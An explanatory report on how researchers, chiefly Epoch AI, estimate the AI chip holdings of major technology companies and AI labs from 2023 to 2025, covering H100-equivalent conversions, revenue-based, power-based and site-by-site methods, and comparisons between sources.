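# How many AI chips the leading technology companies and AI labs hold: estimates for 2023 to 2025

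## What is counted in an estimate of a company's AI chips?

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Developers use them to train models and then to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. The combined capacity of a stock of chips is its compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, calls compute a critical ingredient of AI in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It says that how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it are among the important influences on how AI develops.

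Most of the world's AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, by some definitions, Oracle. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Among the specialist AI developers, xAI (now part of SpaceX) built most of its own capacity, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

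These companies seldom publish a chip count. Instead, they announce the size of one cluster, a single large purchase, or their capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a November 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, looked for a consistent figure for each company, found none, and concluded that such numbers are "hard to find with any precision".

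The few direct statements also use different units. Meta said it would have the equivalent of 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024. Amazon reported in February 2026 that more than 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed". OpenAI gave its capacity as 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Ranking the three companies requires converting these figures to a common unit, and each conversion adds its own assumptions.

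### The chips and the people who count them

Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) make up over 60% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI tracks. The A100 was Nvidia's main AI chip until late 2022. The Hopper generation (H100 and H200) followed, and then Blackwell (B200 and B300). Most Blackwells go into GB200 and GB300 systems, which pair two GPUs with one ordinary processor. Google designs its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and buys them through the chip firm Broadcom. Amazon has Trainium and the older Inferentia, and AMD sells the Instinct line. Huawei sells its Ascend chips mostly to Chinese buyers.

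Epoch AI does not count Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA, Intel's Gaudi or chips from several start-ups. It guesses that together these make up less than 10% of global capacity.

The meaning of "chip" also varies. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped. He counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell package separately, so Epoch AI reads the figure as 3 million chips in the usual sense.

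Epoch AI publishes open databases of chips sold, owned and used, along with its methods. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells detailed industry models and publishes some of its results. TechInsights, another semiconductor research firm, has estimated how many TPUs Google had made, and Omdia, a market-research firm, counts units by buyer. Bloomberg's data give large customers' shares of Nvidia's revenue, from which others infer chip numbers. The LessWrong post combines such sources into a tally for five companies. These sources draw on one another (Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis, TechInsights and Bloomberg), so two matching figures may come from the same report.

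### The H100-equivalent

A TPU and a Blackwell differ so much in speed that a plain count of chips means little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Speed here means arithmetic operations per second, written FLOP/s; FLOP alone means a number of operations. Epoch AI uses the peak rate for dense 8-bit operations, where "dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication, including those by zero. The H100's rate is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Dividing other specifications in Epoch AI's documentation by that number gives the following values.

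| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100, H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 (per GPU) | about 5,000 | 2.53 |
| Google TPUv7 | about 4,600 | about 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 560–800 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 | 0.76–0.81 |

Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips come to about 920,000 H100 equivalents. Conversion raises the count for xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, where 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells come to 276,000 H100 equivalents.

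Unit counts can overstate a fleet's computing power when it contains old chips. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. Epoch AI thinks perhaps 300,000 of them were Trainium2s, and rates the older models at around 30% of a Trainium2. On those assumptions, the 1.3 million chips amount to roughly 400,000 H100e.

Estimators do not all use the same ratios. The LessWrong tally counts a B200 as 2.2 H100s for training, while Epoch AI counts a GB200 as 2.53. Much of that gap comes from the difference between the products. Nvidia rates the GPUs in a GB200 system 10% faster than standalone B200s, and removing that 10% lowers Epoch AI's figure to 2.3. On a purchase of a million Blackwells, using 2.53 instead of 2.2 adds 330,000 H100e to the total. The two estimates also differ on the A100. The LessWrong tally treats an H100 as about 2.25 A100s, while the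 8-bit specifications give 3.2, but A100s are now a small enough part of most fleets that this matters little.

### From 16 bits to 8

Epoch AI has changed how it calculates the unit. A computer can store a number in more or fewer bits (0s and 1s). More bits give more precision but require more storage and more work per operation, and developers have been moving to shorter formats, according to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*. In its 2024 estimate of company holdings, Epoch AI compared chips by their 16-bit speed, at which an H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second. By January 2026, when it published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, it had switched to 8-bit speed.

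Switching between 16-bit and 8-bit speeds doesn't change most chips' ratio to the H100, because they run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as the H100 does. Epoch AI reports the same doubling for the Ascend 910B and assumes it for the 910C.

Older TPUs are the exception. Google's specification for the TPUv4 lists the same peak speed, 275 trillion operations per second, in both 8-bit and 16-bit formats, so one TPUv4 was worth 0.28 H100e on the old basis and is worth 0.14 on the new one. The value of a chip with no 8-bit mode also halves if the divisor stays at 1,979, because Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed for such chips.

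This affects the estimates for Google. One input to the 2024 estimate was a SemiAnalysis report that Google's TPUs sat in data centres drawing over a gigawatt. Epoch AI converted this to the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s by assuming that the whole fleet was as energy-efficient as the TPUv4. On the 8-bit basis, the same assumption would give about half as many. Google's newer TPUs, unlike the v4, double their speed at 8 bits, so the discrepancy shrinks as v4s become a smaller part of the fleet, but Epoch AI's 2024 figure for Google is still in slightly different units from later ones.

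### What peak speed leaves out

Chips doing real work fall well short of the peak speed on their specification sheets. In a comment on the LessWrong post, one reader assumes that a large training run gets 40% of the peak. Chips also differ in memory capacity, memory speed, how well they exchange data with other chips, and how mature their software is. Epoch AI therefore calls its conversions approximate and says they are most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck.

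The H100e unit doesn't count memory, though buyers may be paying substantially for it. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so both count as 1.00 H100e, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with the H100's 80. Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory would add about $4,000 to the price at Nvidia's usual margin.

Memory matters most in inference, especially for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. As a session grows, the model stores intermediate results for all the earlier text (the KV cache) to avoid recomputing them. Long conversations strain the chip's fast memory, as SemiAnalysis explains, and operators have to move part of the cache to slower memory or disks. There is no single correct allowance for this memory use. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that the ratios of arithmetic to memory speed and to memory size vary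 substantially with the model and the kind of agent.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, listed in *AI chips*, its overview of the subject, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI applied the index to its sales data and reported in its *Data Insights* that capacity for agent-style inference had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. The average H100e in the world's stock therefore gained almost 80% in capacity for running agents within a year.

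NVIDIA reports an even larger gap in the same direction, with its GB300 racks running up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200 system on a benchmark called AgentPerf. By the server-power figures that Epoch AI uses (1,944 watts per GB300 and 1,275 per H200), the GB300's peak 8-bit speed per watt is only about 1.7 times the H200's. The figure of 20 is a maximum, measured on a single model and reported by the company that sells the racks, so it is not a safe estimate for a whole fleet. But marketing is unlikely to explain the entire gap. A company that bought mostly Blackwells in 2025 probably has more capacity for agents, relative to a company full of H100s, than their H100e totals suggest. That could soon matter commercially, since Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* names long agent sessions as the work most exposed to a shortage.

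### Owned, operational and used

Suppose everyone agreed on the unit. A company could still have several correct totals, because its chips may be bought but not yet running, or running for somebody else. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has the figures to show this for Google and Meta at the end of 2025. The brackets hold 90% intervals, which run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results of Epoch AI's model. (The ranges in the LessWrong tally are something looser: they mark where its author thinks a plausible best guess might land.)

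| Million H100e, end of 2025 | Owned | Operational | Used by the company's main AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 (4.25–5.85) | 3.42 (2.62–4.55) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Meta | 2.31 (1.87–2.84) | 1.72 (1.31–2.29) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |

A company's owned compute is the compute it has acquired. Epoch AI uses "owned" informally, without a legal or accounting test, and may credit a company with chips it holds jointly with a developer or outside investors. Chips that an AI lab rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's.

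Operational compute counts only the chips already running in data centres. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, so the chips must still be shipped to a data centre and installed. Epoch AI estimates this deployment lag at about six weeks to six months, though the evidence is thin. CoreWeave once said it took about three months after delivery to start earning money from the hardware, but it had cut that to weeks by late 2025. Earlier that year, overheating racks delayed many GB200 systems for months.

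A lag of one quarter makes a large difference when a stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI's estimate of Google's owned compute rose from 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 4.98 million a year later. At a steady rate, the stock would grow 38% a quarter, so the stock of three months earlier would be 72% of the current one. In Epoch AI's own model, 69% of Google's chips are running.

Companies do not always make clear whether the chips they count have been switched on or only delivered. Amazon's "landed" could mean either. Epoch AI leans towards switched on, because Amazon said in the same sentence that customers had taken up all the capacity.

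Used compute is the computing capacity available to a developer, whether owned or rented. Epoch AI counts available chips even when they are idle. Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, shares the company's running chips with outside cloud customers and with products such as search and advertising. Meta Superintelligence Labs similarly shares Meta's chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Meta's users, but its total also includes an estimated 91,000 H100e of rented capacity.

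In this last category, it is debatable whether a developer's total should include the chips that Microsoft, Amazon and Google use to sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own cloud services. Epoch AI follows each developer's accounting, so it counts these chips for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. It thinks the choice could change either estimate by 10–25%.

A lab that rents its chips owns almost none of the ones it uses. OpenAI, for example, had about 1.74 million H100e available at the end of 2025, virtually all of it rented. Those chips already appear in the holdings of Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and its other suppliers, so adding OpenAI's figure to theirs would count the same hardware twice.

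## How are the holdings worked out?

Most ownership estimates start with the seller's sales. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, so outsiders can work out roughly how many chips it sold and then divide them among the buyers. OpenAI buys cloud services instead of chips, so estimates of its capacity start from the electrical power it uses. Outsiders can count chips site by site for a company like xAI, which keeps most of them at two very large sites.

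### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

The revenue method takes Nvidia's data-centre revenue and subtracts sales of networking equipment (the cables and switches that connect chips). It then divides the rest by the average price of a chip and multiplies the result by each buyer's share.

Epoch AI used a simple version in 2024. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $96.4 billion from February 2023 to July 2024. Epoch AI attributed 81–86% of this to AI chips and treated them all as H100s, at $20,000–40,000 each. For the previous year, it attributed 70–83% of $15 billion in revenue to chips and treated them as A100s, at $10,000–15,000 each. The table uses these inputs to estimate how many chips Nvidia sold, then applies the 12–25% of sales that Epoch AI assigned to Microsoft. The middle column uses geometric means for the prices and for Microsoft's share.

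| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips' share of the $96.4 billion | 81% | 83.5% | 86% |
| Price per H100 | $40,000 | $28,300 | $20,000 |
| H100s sold | 2.0 million | 2.8 million | 4.1 million |
| A100s sold in 2022, in H100e | 0.2 million | 0.3 million | 0.4 million |
| Total H100e | 2.2 million | 3.1 million | 4.5 million |
| Microsoft's share | 12% | 17% | 25% |
| Microsoft's H100e | 260,000 | 540,000 | 1,130,000 |

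Epoch AI gives the total as roughly 3 million H100e.

The outer columns exaggerate the uncertainty, because they apply only if every input is at its extreme at once. Epoch AI instead uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the holding many times with a random value for each uncertain input. The interval is the middle 90% of the results. The random values come from log-normal distributions, in which an input is equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor. With the inputs above, Microsoft's interval is roughly 335,000 to 885,000 H100e.

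An interval like this includes only the uncertainties the modeller put in. The errors in the estimates for different companies are also linked, because the estimates all use the same price assumption. If H100s sold for $35,000 on average instead of $28,300, the estimate of every company's H100s would fall by about a fifth, and the companies' order would stay the same. The ranking of Nvidia's customers is therefore more certain than the number of chips each one holds.

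Epoch AI's current model involves less guesswork. Nvidia now reports "compute" and networking revenue separately within its data-centre business. Compute made up 82%, 89% and 84% of data-centre revenue in the fiscal years ending in January 2024, 2025 and 2026, based on figures in the *Segment Information* in Nvidia's annual filing. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's comments to investors to divide each quarter's compute revenue among chip models, and sets a separate price range for each. The range for Hoppers falls from $27,000–35,000 in 2023 to $22,000–30,000 in 2025.

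Price is the least reliable input, because Nvidia doesn't publish its prices and some sales include whole servers. Epoch AI once corrected its code after finding that it used higher prices for 2024–2025 than intended, which had made the chip counts too low.

Jensen Huang has provided one outside check. He said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hoppers, for $100 billion, and what amounts to 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Hopper check is only partly independent, because Epoch AI had already adjusted its Hopper prices partly in light of Huang's figures. The Blackwell count is 15% below Huang's, and Epoch AI hasn't settled why. It may have priced all Blackwells as parts of GB200 and GB300 systems, when some buyers took cheaper versions.

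### Dividing the chips among the buyers

Nvidia's annual filing doesn't show which companies ended up with its chips. For the year to January 2026, Nvidia lists one direct customer with 22% of its revenue and another with 14%, naming neither. These could be distributors or server makers rather than companies such as Microsoft and Meta, because a direct customer is anyone who buys from Nvidia itself. Companies such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers and supply them to cloud companies, which then count as indirect customers. About 20% of Nvidia's revenue that year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, and Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre part of that revenue was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

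In 2024 Epoch AI still used the list of direct customers, cross-checked against Bloomberg's data. Its 2026 ownership model instead starts from analysts' estimates of each hyperscaler's share, adjusted to fit what Nvidia tells investors about its biggest customers as a group.

Nvidia's statements about groups of customers also need interpreting. For most quarters of 2025, it said that "large cloud service providers" made up about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes the phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle but not Meta, and adding Meta would bring the total to about 60%. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said that its top five customers together accounted for slightly over 50%. If Epoch AI has misread the earlier phrase, the shares it estimates for 2025 are several percentage points too high in total. Nvidia (2026) now reports revenue from "Hyperscale" customers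 separately, which should make the group's total easier to determine but will not show how much each company bought.

Capital expenditure (capex) can be used to check the estimates only for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia. Google and Amazon also spend heavily on their own chips, and Amazon on warehouses. Epoch AI multiplied Nvidia's revenue by each company's estimated share and compared the result with that company's capex. If Meta's share had stayed at the 11% that analysts gave for 2024, the fraction of its capex going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, which is odd in a year when AI was presumably driving Meta's spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13% of Nvidia's $194 billion data-centre revenue for the year. This increased Meta's estimated Nvidia spending from about $21 billion to $25 billion, out of total capex of $72 billion. However, when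 Epoch AI estimated Nvidia spending directly from capex, it again got about 11% for Meta, and 18% for Microsoft, where its main model has 21%. The capex check can therefore rule out a share of 5% or 25%, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 11% from 13%.

A share of revenue is also not quite a share of chips, because the biggest buyers pay less per chip. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers get servers for about 5–10% less than neoclouds do. Let *h* be the hyperscalers' share of the market, *d* their discount and *P* the price that everyone else pays. Hyperscalers then pay *P*(1 − *d*), and the average price across all buyers is

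*hP*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)*P* = *P*(1 − *hd*)

Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by this average price gives too few chips. To correct for that, Epoch AI multiplies the count by the average price over the price that hyperscalers pay:

(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50%, the factor is 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount. A company with 21% of the revenue would have 21.5–22.2% of the chips. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the shares.

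Epoch AI also assumes that hyperscalers buy the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, so a hyperscaler that got Blackwells earlier than its rivals would have more compute than estimated. Epoch AI credits chips to the hyperscaler as soon as Nvidia books the sale, so its estimate of a single quarter's purchases may be too high.

### Google's TPUs

Google doesn't sell TPUs the way Nvidia sells GPUs, so there is no TPU revenue to start from. But it buys them from Broadcom, which has to publish accounts. Epoch AI based its 2024 estimate partly on TPU production figures from TechInsights, which had worked them out from the revenue of Broadcom and the memory suppliers. Epoch AI matched these figures to the release dates of the different TPU versions and combined them with a SemiAnalysis report on the power drawn by Google's TPU data centres.

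Epoch AI now uses Broadcom's accounts to make its own estimate of how much Google spends on custom AI chips from Broadcom. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives said custom chips made up roughly 65–70% of such revenue, or $8–8.5 billion. The other main customer for custom chips was Meta, which reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom. That leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. Similar reasoning gives about $12 billion for 2025.

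The price per TPU is harder to find. Epoch AI adds up what a TPU costs to make (the silicon, memory, packaging and remaining parts) and then applies Broadcom's profit margin:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers any margin from 50% to 65% plausible, which puts the price between $2,000 and about $2,900. The same revenue therefore corresponds to 43% more chips at a 50% margin than at a 65% margin.

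The mix of versions matters even more for the number of chips. Epoch AI's middle estimates are $4,100 for a TPUv6e, a cheaper model designed mainly for inference, and $12,000 for a TPUv7. At those prices, Google's $12 billion would buy 2.9 million TPUv6es or 1 million TPUv7s. At least one research firm has put the TPUv7 at $8,000. Epoch AI bases the mix largely on conversations with experts and analysts, and estimates roughly 2 million TPUs a year for both 2024 and 2025. The TPU prices and mix are less certain than the inputs for Nvidia, and TPUs make up about three-quarters of Google's estimated compute.

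### From electrical power to chips

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI reads these as year-end figures and converts each year's increase into chips.

The conversion depends on how much power each chip needs once installed. An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per GPU, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of 1,453 watts. A GPU in a GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts on the same basis but counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e of Hoppers or 1,210 H100e of Blackwells. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would support 1.3 million H100e if it used only Hoppers, or 2.3 million if it used only GB200s.

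To choose a point between these, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling about one quarter earlier. This gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100e for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The biggest uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures refer only to IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment draws. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they do. If they also cover cooling and other building loads, the total drops to just over 1 million H100e. Rounding also makes the early figures less certain. A figure of 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25, an error of up to 25% either way, while the error for 1.9 gigawatts is under 3%.

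Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's chip total from its spending on cloud compute, which press reports put at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It used these totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year, then divided by the going rental price of a GPU. For the end of 2025 this gives 1.64 million H100e, only 6% below the estimate based on power. The two methods share few assumptions, so their agreement is good evidence that the total is about right, and it counts against the reading of just over 1 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimate because OpenAI disclosed its power figures directly, and turning a year's spending into a year-end fleet takes more assumptions.

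A lab's power figure is harder to convert into a number of chips when the lab uses several kinds. Anthropic rents Trainium chips and TPUs as well as Nvidia GPUs, and its power figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. Epoch AI gives that figure a wider margin of error.

### CoreWeave as a test

CoreWeave has published both its number of GPUs and its power capacity, which allows a test of the conversion. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. It therefore added 197,000 GPUs, nearly all of them Hoppers, and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per added GPU. Epoch AI's figure from server specifications is 1,454 watts, about 1% lower.

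The match also suggests that CoreWeave, a large supplier, quotes IT power rather than the power of whole buildings. If it had quoted the power of whole buildings, its figure per GPU should have been noticeably higher than one based on servers alone. OpenAI may follow a different convention.

CoreWeave stopped giving GPU counts in 2025, so the test doesn't cover Blackwells. Its capacity reached 850 megawatts by the end of the year. From this, Epoch AI estimates that it was running about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e. Adding chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed brings the total to about 520,000 GPUs and 852,000 H100e (811,000–866,000). The GPU total doesn't match Epoch AI's figure of 79,000 uninstalled GPUs, which would make it 576,000.

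Epoch AI backs up the estimate for the running fleet in two ways. At typical rental prices, the fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The second, weaker check uses the ratio of compute to power at Stargate Abilene, a Texas data centre built for OpenAI, which was 864 H100e per megawatt in March 2026. That ratio would give CoreWeave 734,000 H100e, close to the estimate. But Abilene runs on Blackwells, so it should have far more compute per megawatt than CoreWeave's fleet, about half of which is Hoppers. Epoch AI's current record for Abilene, 824 megawatts and 1.02 million H100e, works out at about 1,240 H100e per megawatt, so the earlier match was probably a coincidence.

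### Counting site by site

For xAI, Epoch AI adds up the chips in xAI's data centres instead of using Nvidia's accounts. Colossus 1 accounts for 276,000 H100e. The first part of Colossus 2, with 110,000 Blackwells, adds 278,000, for a total of about 554,000 at the end of 2025. Company statements support most of these numbers, so the counts are among the more reliable ones, but the dates are less certain. A second group of 110,000 Blackwells came online by April 2026, and Epoch AI sees a one-in-three chance that some of it was running by the end of December. If all of it had been, xAI's total would have been 50% higher. Site records also leave out chips that have arrived but aren't yet running, so they tend to understate what a company owns.

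Less information is available about most sites. Epoch AI finds them through news reports, permits and satellite images, and often has to judge their size from the cooling equipment outside. It estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from features such as the number and size of its fans, multiplies by the number of units, and adjusts the total to get IT power. Dividing IT power by the power per chip gives the number of chips.

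Estimates based on cooling equipment can be accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook the cooling units for another type and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment on the outside, so the method doesn't work for them.

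When Epoch AI has no evidence of which chips a site contains, it infers them from its own estimates of what the owner has been buying, so its estimates for those sites can't be used as an independent check on the ownership figures.

Estimating a company's whole fleet from a few sites is even riskier. In January 2026 Epoch AI used evidence from two large Amazon campuses to estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in total. The next month Amazon put the figure at 1.4 million. Epoch AI's estimate of about 1 million chips at the two campuses is compatible with Amazon's total, and the problem was guessing how many chips Amazon had elsewhere.

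Counting the chips in known systems misses a large part of most companies' fleets. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems and estimates that they held about 10% of the performance of all AI chips ever produced, and about 15% of the largest companies' stocks. Google's TPUs were especially hard to find, because Google says little about where it installs them.

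Coverage has improved since. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Epoch AI's data-centre records covered more than 60 sites, running or under construction, and about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. By 3 December, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate, based mostly on the revenue method. Small sites are the most likely to be missing.

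Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) covers less. It lists named clusters from public sources and separates deployed chips from those still being installed or only announced. On 1 July 2026 it listed 460,904 Hoppers in operation, about 12% of the 4 million that Huang said Nvidia had sold. The largest CoreWeave entry among them is a cluster of 42,000 H200s, though CoreWeave had reported 250,000 GPUs in total eighteen months earlier. Records can differ even for well-known sites. Air Street Press still listed about 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 as being installed in July 2026, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the first 110,000 were running by October 2025.

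## How many chips did each company own from 2023 to 2025?

Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. Microsoft had roughly two-thirds as much, and Amazon and Meta each had a little under half as much. A year earlier, Google and Microsoft had almost the same amount. For 2023 there are only scattered reports of H100 purchases, which leave out Google's TPUs and so can't show which company had the most compute.

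| Company | H100s reported, end of 2023 | LessWrong tally, end of 2024 (H100e) | Epoch AI, end of 2024 (H100e) | Epoch AI, end of 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50,000 | 1–1.5 million | 1.36 million | 4.98 million |
| Microsoft | 150,000 | 750,000–900,000 | 1.28 million* | 3.4 million* |
| Amazon | 50,000 | – | 0.8 million* | 2.4 million* |
| Meta | 150,000 | about 600,000 | 829,000 | 2.31 million |
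| Oracle | 50,000 | – | 0.3 million* | 1.1 million* |
| CoreWeave | 53,000 GPUs of all kinds | – | 250,000 GPUs | 852,000 |
| xAI | – | about 100,000 | 167,000 | 554,000 |

*Calculated from Epoch AI's market shares and its totals for Meta and Google.

The 2023 figures come from earlier reports collected in the LessWrong tally, except for CoreWeave's, which comes from the company's filings. A fuller estimate for 2023 would have a wide margin of error, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists most hyperscalers' shares of Nvidia's sales before 2024 among its more uncertain inputs. The last two columns show chips sold to each company, except that xAI's figures and CoreWeave's 250,000 cover only chips already running.

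The starred figures take some arithmetic. Epoch AI gives Microsoft 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in both 2024 and 2025, and Meta 11% and then about 13%. Meta had 603,000 H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2024 and added 1.24 million in 2025. Scaling these up by the ratio of the two companies' shares gives Microsoft's Nvidia chips:

603,000 × (21 ÷ 11) + 1,240,000 × (21 ÷ 13) ≈ 3.15 million H100e

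AMD chips add nearly 0.3 million if Microsoft bought three for every five that Meta bought, the ratio Omdia estimated for 2024. The same method gives Oracle about 1.1 million.

Amazon's share of Nvidia's sales is about the same as Google's or slightly higher, which implies that it owns at least 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips. Its 1.4 million Trainium2s add 0.92 million H100e, and its older Trainium and Inferentia chips add perhaps 0.2 million.

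The five hyperscalers together held about 14.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, which matches Epoch AI's statement that they held 71% of the world's compute, out of a total of about 20 million. Because both figures come from Epoch AI's model, the match only confirms the arithmetic. Amazon's and Meta's totals are too close to rank, especially since the count excludes Meta's own MTIA chips. Epoch AI says Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of these.

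### How much bigger is Microsoft than Meta?

For the end of 2024, the LessWrong tally gives Microsoft 750,000–900,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's shares imply 1.28 million. Both calculations start from about 600,000 H100e of Nvidia chips at Meta. Most of the gap comes from the next step: the tally's author took Microsoft's stock to be 25–50% larger than Meta's, and Epoch AI's shares make Microsoft's Nvidia purchases about 90% larger. (AMD chips, which the tally left out, account for the rest.)

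The ratio depends on which analyst figures one uses. The last column below shows what each would imply for Microsoft if Meta had 600,000.

| Source | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon | Google | Implied Microsoft total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, undated version in the LessWrong tally (share of Nvidia's revenue) | 15% | 13% | 6% | 6% | 690,000 |
| Bloomberg, August 2024 (share of Nvidia's revenue) | 19% | 10% | 6% | 7% | 1.14 million |
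| Bloomberg, January 2025 (share of Nvidia's revenue) | 19% | 9.3% | 7.5% | 5.6% | 1.23 million |
| Omdia (Hoppers bought in 2024) | 485,000 | 224,000 | 196,000 | 169,000 | 1.30 million |

It is unclear which years the 15% and 13% refer to. They would fit 2023, when Microsoft and Meta reportedly had 150,000 H100s each, but Nvidia's filings are evidence against them even for that year. Nvidia has to disclose customers that provide more than 10% of its revenue. According to the tally, only one indirect customer passed that threshold in the year to January 2024, at about 19%, and a second passed it only briefly in the following three quarters. If Meta had accounted for 13% of revenue, Nvidia should have disclosed it too, unless it misjudged where its chips ended up. The later Bloomberg figures and the higher estimate for Microsoft fit the filings better.

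The one piece of contrary evidence is a filing that, according to the tally, puts Microsoft's share at 13% for the first half of 2024. However, the passages the tally quotes about indirect customers give only "10% or more".

Omdia's counts seem too low. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024, well above Omdia's total for all buyers, and suggests that Omdia may have covered only part of the year. Epoch therefore uses only Omdia's proportions. It scales the five largest buyers' shares to add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue, which gives Microsoft 18% and Meta 8.4%, and then averages these shares with Bloomberg's.

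Because of that averaging, Epoch AI's estimate for Microsoft can't confirm Bloomberg's or Omdia's. The LessWrong tally isn't independent of Epoch AI's work either. It says Epoch AI's 2024 estimate mostly agreed with its own but probably used much of the same evidence, and it thanks Josh You, who works on Epoch AI's compute estimates, for comments on a draft. Both the tally and Epoch AI relied on Bloomberg for Nvidia's customers and on SemiAnalysis for Google.

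### Checking what the companies said

Much of the tally is based on Meta's target of 600,000 H100 equivalents, announced in January 2024. Epoch AI notes that Meta never said whether it met that target.

The best support for the target is Epoch AI's revenue-based estimate, which is nearly the same. It gives Meta 603,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, with a 90% interval of 448,000 to 804,000, and uses analysts' revenue shares that are separate from Meta's announcement. The match is weaker if Meta was also counting AMD chips, because Epoch AI's total is then 829,000. The AMD count is also somewhat uncertain, because it depends on Omdia's report that Meta bought about half of all units of AMD's main AI chip in 2024, which Epoch AI treats as a high-end figure.

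Omdia's count of Nvidia chips is harder to reconcile with Meta's target of 600,000 H100e. Omdia counted 224,000 Hoppers in 2024, which brings the total to 374,000 when added to the 150,000 H100s reported a year earlier. The remaining 226,000 H100e would have to come mostly from A100s, and Meta would need 500,000 to 700,000 of them, depending on the conversion ratio. That is more than half of the A100s that Nvidia could have sold in 2022 under Epoch AI's early price assumptions. Either Omdia missed many of Meta's Hoppers or Meta fell well short of its target. The first seems more likely, because Meta had planned to buy about 340,000 Hoppers in 2024, about 50% more than Omdia counted.

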